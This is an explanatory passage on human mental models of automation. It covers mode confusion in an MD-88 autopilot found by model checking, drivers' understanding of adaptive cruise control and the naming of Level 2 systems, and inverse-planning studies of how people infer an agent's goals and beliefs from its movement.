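A simulator study can only test a few situations. John Rushby, a computer scientist, developed a way to search all of them, if someone can write both the automation and a pilot's model of it as state machines. A state machine is a list of the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), he worked through a surprise that an airline crew had in a NASA simulator study of the DC-9 and MD-88.

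The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received permission to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000. This armed the altitude capture, which stops a climb at the chosen altitude. He set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to make the autopilot hold a constant airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode called ALT CAP, which brings the aircraft smoothly into level flight. It also disarmed the capture, because levelling off had begun.

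A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP and back into vertical speed mode. The capture was no longer armed, so the autopilot would not stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

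His explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, and he had cancelled the levelling-off himself by turning the wheel. In planning-model terms, turning the wheel had a delete effect in ALT CAP that it did not have earlier in the climb. If he had kept believing his explanation, he would have checked the arming more carefully next time and could have been surprised in the same way again.

Rushby first described the autopilot with two variables: its pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether the capture is armed. He then wrote a rule for each event. For example, when the aircraft nears the chosen altitude with the capture armed, the mode becomes ALT CAP and the capture disarms. When the pilot selects vertical speed, the mode becomes vertical speed and nothing else changes.

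Next he wrote down a model that a pilot might reasonably have. Its one variable is whether the autopilot will stop at the chosen altitude. The capture button turns this variable on or off, reaching the altitude turns it off, and changing the climb rate has no effect. The model leaves out ALT CAP, which need not matter, since a useful mental model omits details that the pilot can safely ignore.

He then stated what it means for the two to agree. The real autopilot will stop the climb if the capture is armed or if the mode is ALT CAP, so the pilot's model is right when

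pilot expects a stop = (capture armed) or (mode is ALT CAP)

Finally, a program called Murφ tried every event in every state it could reach, looking for one in which the two sides differed. There are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of values to check. In 0.24 seconds, the program found this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
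| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows the captain's mistake. The models diverge when he turns the wheel, but he is not surprised until the aircraft passes 5,000 feet. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, show the same divergence in diagrams that a reader can compare by eye. The program is needed for larger systems, which can have millions of states.

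The program was also useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new surprise. A pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would now disarm the capture without expecting to. After he fixed that, the program found another. Pressing the capture button a second time during ALT CAP would turn off the capture in the pilot's model, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. Rushby made the button inactive in that mode, and the program found no further disagreement.

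Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture was armed could flip at any moment. If a light showed the capture's actual state and the pilot checked it before acting, the repaired design still produced no surprises after her own actions.

The method finds what would surprise a pilot who has the assumed model, but it cannot show how many pilots have that model. Rushby inferred the model from what seemed natural and did not interview anyone. He also did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 in every detail. The search doesn't cover cases where a pilot has the right model but is too busy to apply it.

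Bredereke and Lankenau later defined a mismatch more precisely, as a case where the machine does something the user's model rules out or fails to do something the model requires. A user who knows that she can't tell which of two things will happen is not confused when either one does, because her model is partial, in the sense used earlier, but not false.

### The pilot's model or the design?

Accident investigators often respond to mode confusion by recommending better training. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has recently reported on several incidents involving Embraer 190 airliners. Its *E190 airliner's high rate of descent highlights importance of monitoring autoflight system* (2024) describes a flight that descended too fast towards Alice Springs in August 2023. In another incident, near Honiara in the Solomon Islands, a crew lost track of the mode and the aircraft became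 too slow. The ATSB found that crews were not checking the speed selector properly before takeoff, probably because of a training deficiency. It also cited a circular that named inadequate training and system knowledge as a key factor in mode confusion.

The Daily Beast's *Autopilot Steers Plane Towards Mountain as Pilots Distracted* described a night flight from Cairns in July 2025. When the first officer engaged the autopilot after takeoff, the aircraft began turning towards high ground. The captain noticed and told him to correct it. All three flights belonged to the same airline, so they show that such surprises still happen but not how often.

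Rushby disagreed with the emphasis on pilots, arguing that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately." Mauro and colleagues, by contrast, think designers can improve the displays but cannot make the automation much simpler, because it has to handle a complicated and changing environment. They want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what information it uses, what its targets are and what happens when it reaches or misses them.

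The two main examples support different sides. The autothrottle rule is short and depends on the aircraft's speed, which a pilot can read off an instrument, so a pilot could learn it, but most of those tested hadn't. In the MD-88, a pilot could also learn the rule about ALT CAP, since the relevant part of the autopilot has only four states. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, far too soon to have read the new label. Even if he had known every rule, he would have been wrong about which one applied. He then had roughly 15 seconds to notice the change before passing 5,000 feet. A better display might have helped him notice in time, but only a different design would have made turning the wheel harmless.

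Rushby's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could learn such a system. It is more convincing if "plausible model" means one that pilots will still have after years of routine flights. He proposed that designers start with the model in the training manual, remove the rules that pilots are likely to forget, merge the ones they are likely to confuse, and keep changing the automation until the simplified model correctly predicts its behavior.

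Other researchers doubt that the explanation must be either the pilots' mental models or the autopilot's design. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Hourizi and Johnson think that pilots tend to notice evidence that confirms the mode they expect and overlook other evidence. Sarter and Woods blamed both the pilots' models and the displays, and pointed out that each makes the other worse. If the display doesn't show clearly what the automation is doing, pilots cannot use the automation's behaviour to correct their models.

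Airlines can change their training much sooner than manufacturers can replace cockpits. Mumaw gave this as a reason for Boeing to begin with training in 2000, while it worked on new displays. Boeing's training material was meant to explain why each mode exists and when to use it, because existing courses mostly taught pilots which buttons to press.

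## Driver assistance: how expectations change with use

Airlines train pilots to use cockpit automation, but most people who buy a car that can control its own speed or steering get no such training. They form their idea of the system from its name, whatever they happen to read, and how the car behaves.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver sets, and slows the car when necessary to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Partial automation adds steering that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. ACC alone is Level 1, and ACC combined with lane centring is Level 2. At both levels, the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. The driver may stop watching only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 must still be ready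 to take over when the system signals for it.

ACC has a small M_A. Its goal is the set speed and the minimum gap, its actions are speeding up and braking, and its state of the world includes little more than the car's own speed and whatever the sensors detect ahead. Suppose a driver sets 110 km/h and catches up with a lorry doing 80. Her car slows to 80 and follows. On a bend, the radar loses the lorry, although the driver can still see it. The road in M_A is now empty, so the car speeds up towards 110. If she expected it to keep following, she was right about its goal and actions but wrong about the state of the world in M_A, because she assumed that the car detects what she sees.

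### The limits drivers get wrong

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested whether people notice such gaps. In the test, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes E-Class and said what its ACC and lane centring were doing. Half first had a short introduction to the dashboard icons.

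Almost everyone understood when adaptive cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected another vehicle. Most people did not understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of range. The introduction didn't help with this, but it did help with lane centring. Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell when the system had stopped steering, while many trained ones could tell but often couldn't explain why it had stopped. They had learned that a grey steering wheel means no steering, but not that the cameras need visible lane lines. Someone with only this functional model of the icon can react to it but will have trouble predicting when it will turn grey.

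*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* surveyed 287 users in China. They knew the functions of adaptive cruise control better than those of lane centring, and their knowledge of the systems' limits was moderate and varied widely. Some drivers do not even know whether they use a driver assistance system. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025) analysed a survey of 838 drivers to find out what predicts this response.

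### Three descriptions of the same system

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) studied what happens to drivers' first idea of adaptive cruise control (ACC) once they start using it. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of an ACC system, including its problems. Another read an idealised description that left the problems out. The third read an overcritical one that added problems the system did not have.

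Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks, with the same ACC. The groups differed only in what they had read, so the experiment could show whether a wrong description has a lasting effect or whether driving corrects it.

Beggiato and Krems used questionnaires to measure each group's trust, acceptance and mental model of the system. To avoid relying only on self-reports, they also recorded how often participants completed a visual side task during each drive. They reasoned that a driver who expects trouble will neglect the side task to watch the road.

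Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that the beliefs of the other two groups moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Drivers given the idealised description had no reason to expect the problems, so they cut back on the side task only after they had met each problem once. On later drives, they cut back in the same situations. Drivers given the overcritical description gradually stopped expecting the problems that never occurred, and on the second drive they were already paying less attention in those situations.

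Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the correctly informed group. They also rose in the overcritical group, but from a lower starting point. In the idealised group they fell from drive to drive and did not recover, even though these drivers ended up with a fairly accurate mental model.

The correctly informed drivers had met the same problems and their trust had grown, so the problems alone cannot explain the idealised group's loss of trust. Each problem was an automation surprise for the idealised group, whereas the correctly informed drivers had read that it would happen. Beggiato concluded that a description should not hide a system's problems, since too many warnings lower trust only at the start.

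### True warnings fade too

The overcritical group was right to drop its extra warnings, because they were false. But drivers also drop true warnings if nothing happens to confirm them. In Beggiato's follow-up on real roads, participants had read about the system's actual limits in the owner's manual, but the limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

A driver can't easily tell from her own trips whether a warning is false or describes a rare problem. Suppose she is 90% sure of a warning that her car may fail to brake for a stopped vehicle, and then makes ten trips without seeing it happen. If a real problem would show up on half of all trips, her confidence should fall to less than 1% under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). If it would show up on one trip in a hundred, her confidence should fall only to 89%.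 A driver who forgets a warning about a rare problem after a few weeks has therefore lowered her expectation of it much more than her evidence justifies, and the rare problems may well be the dangerous ones. Beggiato recommended that cars remind drivers of such limits from time to time on the dashboard display.

### The learning curve on real roads

For the follow-up, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), had 15 drivers who had never used ACC drive a test car along the same route ten times over two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, which means that the first few attempts bring most of the improvement. In its usual form, the time a task takes on attempt n is

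T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where b is a constant that sets how fast the person learns. If b were 0.5, a task that took 100 seconds on the first attempt would take 71 on the second, 45 on the fifth and 32 on the tenth.

The review *Trust in automated vehicles* reports that the drivers' trust rose steeply after the first session and was stable after the fifth. By then they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. Trust and acceptance did not decline afterwards, although both had declined in the idealised group in the simulator. Beggiato took these results as a reason to give explanations early, when people are learning most.

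The figure of 185 km is only a rough guide because it comes from 15 drivers on one route. The curve may also have levelled off partly because drivers met nothing new on that route. Their views of ACC had stopped changing, but they were also forgetting the limits they had not encountered, so a stable mental model is not necessarily complete.

Evidence from ordinary car use is less encouraging. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, followed new users of ACC for six months. *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* reports that the groups that knew little about the system did not improve, and some understood less in the last test than in the first. This conflicts with the simulator result, where three drives were enough to correct the expectations set by a bad description. One possible reason is that Beggiato and Krems built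 the problems into their motorway, so every driver met them. Someone who commutes on a clear, straight road may use ACC for months without meeting one. However, the six-month study was small because the COVID-19 pandemic cut its sample.

### What a name suggests before the first drive

Drivers have expectations of a system even before they read a description of it. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) studied how much the name of a Level 2 system affects those expectations. In a 2018 telephone survey, interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers which activities would be safe while such a system was running. Each driver answered for two names, picked at random from five: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The interviewers did not mention the carmakers or explain what the systems do.

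Forty-eight per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Autopilot also had the highest share for every other activity in the survey, including reading a book and texting. Six per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the other names. All five systems required an attentive driver. Super Cruise was the only one that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, and it used a camera to check where they were looking.

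The names were assigned at random, so they must account for the differences, but people may have been responding to more than the word itself. Autopilot was probably the best known of the five, and some respondents may have been recalling news about Tesla. The survey also covered drivers in general, few of whom had used a Level 2 system, so it shows what people expect before using one rather than what owners believe after a year.

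AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concluded that subtle differences in the information consumers read about a system can strongly influence what they expect of it, and that this information should be balanced as well as technically accurate.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla had used in advertising since May 2021 (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The advertising also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." An administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings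 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

Tesla complied by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). It had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". On 17 February, the California DMV announced that Tesla would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

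Four days earlier, however, Tesla had sued to reverse the decision and regain the right to use the names. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that the features do not make the car autonomous. Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

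Teoh's survey does not settle that dispute, because his respondents heard only a system's name, and none of Tesla's statements. Beggiato's results suggest that a warning at purchase would not be enough, since drivers tend to forget limits they never encounter. He recommended something closer to repeated warnings in the car. But a buyer who starts with an idealised picture and learns the limits from the car's failures is in the same position as the group whose trust kept falling.

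### Training and better displays

Training can improve drivers' understanding, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) noted that researchers know little about which features make it effective. The foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026) reports that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction. The foundation has therefore developed optional in-car training, either as a video to watch while parked or as short interactive messages along the route.

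Owner's manuals are a poor guide to driver assistance. Zhang (2025) reviewed manuals from several carmakers and found that they describe adaptive cruise control and lane keeping inconsistently, so a driver who has studied one manual may be wrong about her next car. *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies* reports interviews with 14 instructors in four European countries, who said that their courses made drivers less likely to rely too much on the automation. The instructors observe many drivers closely, but they were judging their own teaching.

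Drivers can learn the limits of a car's automation from its interface while they drive. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023), drivers used a partially automated car with one of two interfaces and then rated whether the automation could handle any type of bend, which it could not. Those whose interface used several senses averaged 6.24 for accuracy, compared with 4.30 for the others. Both groups also improved with practice, from 4.66 after one drive to 5.93 after another. The scores varied a lot within each group, and the paper gives detailed results only for questions with a significant effect, so the benefit may not extend to other limits.

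Researchers working with the self-driving car company Motional tried explaining the car's behaviour directly. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), safety drivers on a private track said why they thought the car had acted as it did, both before and after they saw an explanation. The researchers repeated the test using video replays, with other drivers and engineers from Motional and with members of the public recruited online. When they compared people's answers with the actual reason for the car's behaviour, they found that the explanations had improved the mental models of both professionals and lay people. The effect could be weaker in everyday driving, where nobody asks drivers to stop and explain what the car just did.

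### Does a better model make people drive more safely?

The side task in the 2013 experiment is the best evidence that what drivers read about a system affects their attention. The researchers assigned the descriptions, and the drivers who knew about a problem looked up in time for it. The side task measured attention in a simulator, however, and an attentive driver may still brake too late.

*The Impact of Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, examined how 78 experienced drivers responded to situations that ACC might not handle, such as a slow motorcycle ahead. They drove in a simulator with a complete Toyota Camry cab. One group had a strong model of ACC and scored 93% on a test of it, while the other had a weak model and scored 66%. Drivers in the later six-month study fell between these two groups in both knowledge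 and driving performance, which suggests that the strong group drove better. But the researchers formed the groups using a screening questionnaire, so the people who understood ACC may also have been more careful drivers to begin with.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 people, some of whom already used ACC. The users' mental model of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. In the six-month study, by contrast, participants' scores did not predict how they handled difficult situations in the simulator. The AAA Foundation thought this was probably because the sample was small. That is plausible, but it remains unclear whether mental models predict the reactions of drivers who have used ACC in their own cars.

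Even a perfect mental model would not prevent every accident. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who texts her spouse while a Level 2 system is steering. She may think the car is in a mode that lets her stop watching the road, or she may know it isn't and text anyway. Someone with a wrong model can also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts her to, just as Bill sometimes set his thermostat correctly for the wrong reason.

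The same doubt applies to the fatal Tesla crashes that IIHS cites, in which Autopilot was on and the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. The data do not show what those drivers believed. A different name or better training might have helped any who thought the car could drive itself. Those who knew it could not needed a safeguard that works whatever they believe, such as a camera that detects when they look away from the road.

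## The food-truck experiments: inferring goals and beliefs from movement

Drivers learn about a car's automation partly from its name and manual, but people can also form an idea of what an agent wants just by watching it move, even when it is a piece of cardboard. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduates a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. All the others described living beings, usually people. Nineteen told a connected story, for example about two men fighting over a woman.

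People also expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, and they do so from early in life. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Then they took the obstacle away. As Gergely recounts in *What should a robot learn from an infant*, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although they had seen the jump many times. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Other infants had first watched the small circle jump while the obstacle stood behind it and blocked nothing. They looked equally long at both movements, presumably because the jump had never made sense as a way to reach anything.

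Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds can infer an agent's goal from its movement without attributing any beliefs or desires to it. An infant only has to relate the movement to its end point and the physical obstacles, and assume that the agent uses the most efficient means available. They think the same assumption later guides reasoning about mental states. Liu and Spelke (2016) still considered the origins of this ability an open question.

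The employee who expected the delivery robot to take the shorter corridor also relied on this assumption to predict the route from the goal. Someone who sees the route but doesn't know the goal can use the same assumption to infer the goal, which is called inverse planning.

### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. For each goal the agent might have, every available action has a value, which is minus the cost of taking that action and then continuing efficiently to the goal. The observer assumes that the agent usually picks actions with high values but sometimes picks a worse one:

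P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal was before she saw anything. The sign ∝ means she works out the right-hand side for every goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

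Suppose a hungry student wants lunch from either truck A or truck B. If he steps left, the remaining cost is 4 units if he wants A and 6 if he wants B. If he steps right, the costs are the other way round. He steps left. With β = 1, the probability of that step if he wants A is

e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

and if he wants B it is 0.12. If the observer thought the two trucks equally likely at first, her belief in A is now 0.88. In other words, the odds on A have gone from 1 to about 7.4. If he then faces the same choice again and steps left again, the odds are multiplied by another 7.4 to reach about 55, and her belief in A rises to 0.98.

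She can also predict his next step by weighting the prediction from each goal by her belief in that goal. After one step to the left, the chance that he steps left again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

| β | Belief in A after one left step | Belief in A after two | After one left step, chance that the next is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
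| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |

When β is 0, the observer thinks the agent moves at random, so she learns nothing from watching it. When β is high, one step in the wrong direction is almost enough to rule a goal out. In the terms used earlier for planners, the goal is the unknown part of M_H, and β is how well the observer thinks the agent searches.

The observer's starting beliefs also matter. If the student had gone to B so often that the observer gave A only a 10% chance, one step to the left would raise that chance to 45%, and a second step would raise it to 86%.

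### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. Sixteen people watched animations of a small circle moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them the circles were members of an intelligent alien species. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

A wall stood in the circle's way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the wall was solid, a circle that went around it could equally well have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about the same. When the wall had a gap and the circle still took the same path around it, people thought B less likely, because a circle heading for B could have taken a shorter route through the gap.

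The researchers compared people's average ratings with four versions of the calculation. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, the third allowed one stop before the final goal, and the fourth was a simple rule that used only the most recent movement. In one further experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In another, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version and people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

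| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning. The two differed mainly in a few trials where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the whole path fitted one better.

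The third experiment separates them much better. It is also the closest to working beside a planner, because people had to predict what the alien would do. They expected a detour when the alien had earlier gone well out of its way to pass through one spot, and they were surer when it had come to that spot from different starting places. A small bend in the path did not persuade them, since it could have been chance.

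But no single version did best in all three experiments. In two of the tasks, people seem to have considered that the agent might change goals, and in the third, that it might have planned stops. So inverse planning describes how people weigh the goals they consider, but it doesn't predict which goals they will consider.

What people are told about an agent may also affect how much they infer from its movements. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The changing-goals version matched people's answers best at β = 0.5, compared with 2 in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues thought the instruction might have made people expect less reliable aliens, but the task was also harder, which could explain the difference.

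### The student who turned back

These calculations assume that the alien knows the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to agents that can be wrong about the world. In the main scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

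Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. If he had liked Korean best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had preferred Lebanese to Korean, he would not have turned back. They also concluded that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. His favourite truck was not on campus, so a rule that picks the goal from the objects in view would have missed it.

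To reach such conclusions by calculation, the observer considers many combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For each one, she works out what the student can see along the way, how that changes his beliefs, and what he would then do:

P(desires, beliefs, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

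The first factor on the right is the same rule with β, except that an action's value is now an average over what the student thinks possible.

Whether the student's walk makes sense depends on both his desires and his beliefs. Suppose walking around the building takes 6 units of effort, and he would enjoy Mexican food 20 units more than Korean. The walk is worthwhile if he thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the Mexican truck is there. If he would enjoy it only 8 units more, he must think the chance is above 75%. An observer who sees him set off can conclude that he is either very keen on Mexican food or fairly confident of finding it, but she can't tell which from the walk alone.

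In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and starting beliefs in such scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online had to work out where three food carts were. They could see the path of someone searching for lunch and knew his order of preference, but they couldn't see the carts, some of which might be closed.

The researchers compared the full calculation with three simpler ones. One assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third used only cues from his movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck, and left out what he might think.

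| Calculation | Student's desires | Student's beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues matched people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full calculation did, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to people's answers. Even then, the cues' predictions clustered into two groups, while people's ratings were more varied. For the carts, the researchers had to fit 48 new weights, and the match was still much worse. The full calculation worked in both experiments using the same principles.

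The model's correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fell into seven types and people's ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers took the type into account, the model's predictions for individual scenarios added almost nothing. The researchers also left out five of the 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't show what people conclude when an agent behaves irrationally.

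All these figures measure how closely people's answers agree with a calculation. The student was an animated triangle with no actual desires, so the figures cannot measure whether people were right about him.

### Agents that plan badly

In the calculations so far, an agent works out the best plan for its goal and occasionally makes a mistake in carrying it out. Real agents also make poor plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can consider only a limited number of states before it has to move. It follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

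Their program tracks such an agent using a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the guesses, gives more weight to those that match its movements and drops the ones that don't. The program doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance, which would be impossible in all but the simplest worlds.

An observer's reading of a change of direction depends on how she thinks agents plan. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key opens only one door. It picks up one key, sets off, and then goes back for another. An observer who thinks that agents plan perfectly but slip now and then will think it went back to correct a slip, which reveals little about its goal. The older method makes this assumption, and it kept favouring a yellow gem. An observer who thinks that agents plan only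 a short way ahead will infer that the agent has just noticed it needs a second key. This suggests that it wants the blue gem, the only one that requires two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with the older method's. The new method also did fairly well on paths made by five people. Three quarters of the way along, it ranked the correct gem first out of three in 79% of cases.

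The sample of eight people is very small, but the result bears on Dennett's observation that people doubt an agent's rationality last. It suggests that people can allow for short-sighted planning while they are still working out the goal. They may find this easier when the agent makes mistakes they would make themselves, such as forgetting a key, but a machine's search can also go wrong in ways that no person's would.

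### When the agent is a robot

The assumption of efficient action should fit a planner even better than it fits people. Discussing the food-truck results, Baker and colleagues suggest that people probably walk to lunch efficiently, but that observers may expect them to be more rational than they are in other matters. A planner that always finds the optimal plan is as rational as the calculation requires. The observer's inferences can still be badly wrong if the rest of her M_H is incomplete.

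The employee sees the delivery robot choose the 35-metre corridor over the 20-metre one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a daily errand in the long corridor, which would make it go that way 95% of the time. Without an errand, the detour would waste 15 metres, so if β is 0.2 per metre, she expects the robot to take it only about 5% of the time. After one detour, her belief in the errand should rise to about 69%, and after a second to about 98%. In fact, the robot has no errand and takes the long corridor because it cannot fit its arm through the short one. She hadn't considered that explanation, so each detour makes her more certain of something false, even though her calculation is correct.

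Wrong assumptions about what a robot can perceive are another likely source of error. In the food-truck experiments, the researchers drew the student's field of view on the screen, so participants did not have to guess what he could see. Someone watching a robot usually has to judge this from what she can see herself. Suppose an employee watches a robot enter a storeroom, pass a parcel and leave without it. At first she thinks the robot is equally likely to want the parcel or not. She also thinks that a robot that wanted the parcel and saw it would leave it behind 12% of the time, and that a robot that didn't want it or didn't see it would leave it behind 88% of the time. If she assumes the robot saw the parcel, she should now be 88% sure that the robot didn't want it. If she knows that its camera misses half of all parcels, she should be only 64% sure. If she knows that the camera cannot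 detect parcels of that kind at all, her estimate should stay at 50%, because she has learned nothing about what the robot wants.

The driver whose cruise control stopped detecting a lorry on a bend had made the same error about perception. The food-truck results suggest that people can imagine an agent that knows less than they do, since their judgements of the student's beliefs had no correlation with the calculation in which he knew everything. People probably make this error because they don't know enough about a machine's sensors and assume that it detects whatever they can see. If so, a display of what the sensors are detecting should help.

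### Autonomy and feelings

People also attribute more to machines than goals and perceptions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied whether believing that a machine has one mental capacity leads people to believe it has others. They ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary office assistant, Corion. They defined autonomy as Corion's ability to govern itself and sentience as its ability to sense and feel.

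In the first experiment, some of the 254 participants read that Corion acted independently, could turn itself on whenever it liked and had switched from calculations to reading about the wind. The rest read that it could do none of this. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75, compared with 12 in the second group. The first description also raised sentience ratings by about 30 points, although it did not mention feelings.

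The second experiment, with 256 other people, did the reverse. Some participants read that Corion had moods and had enjoyed a cool breeze, and others read that it felt nothing. The first group rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, although their description was about senses and feelings. Across all four experiments, sentience raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience. Sentience also did more to increase people's moral concern for AI, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening.

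Both inferences can be wrong, since a thermostat acts without anyone's permission but feels nothing, and a creature could feel pain without being able to choose its own goals. A person who thinks a chatbot has feelings may therefore expect it to pursue its own aims when it has no means of doing so. But Pauketat and colleagues could not show that these attributions change people's predictions, because they asked what Corion was like, not what it would do next. The description of the autonomous Corion also mentioned inner goals and decisions, which some readers might reasonably have taken as signs of a mind.

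### A shortcut or a mistake?

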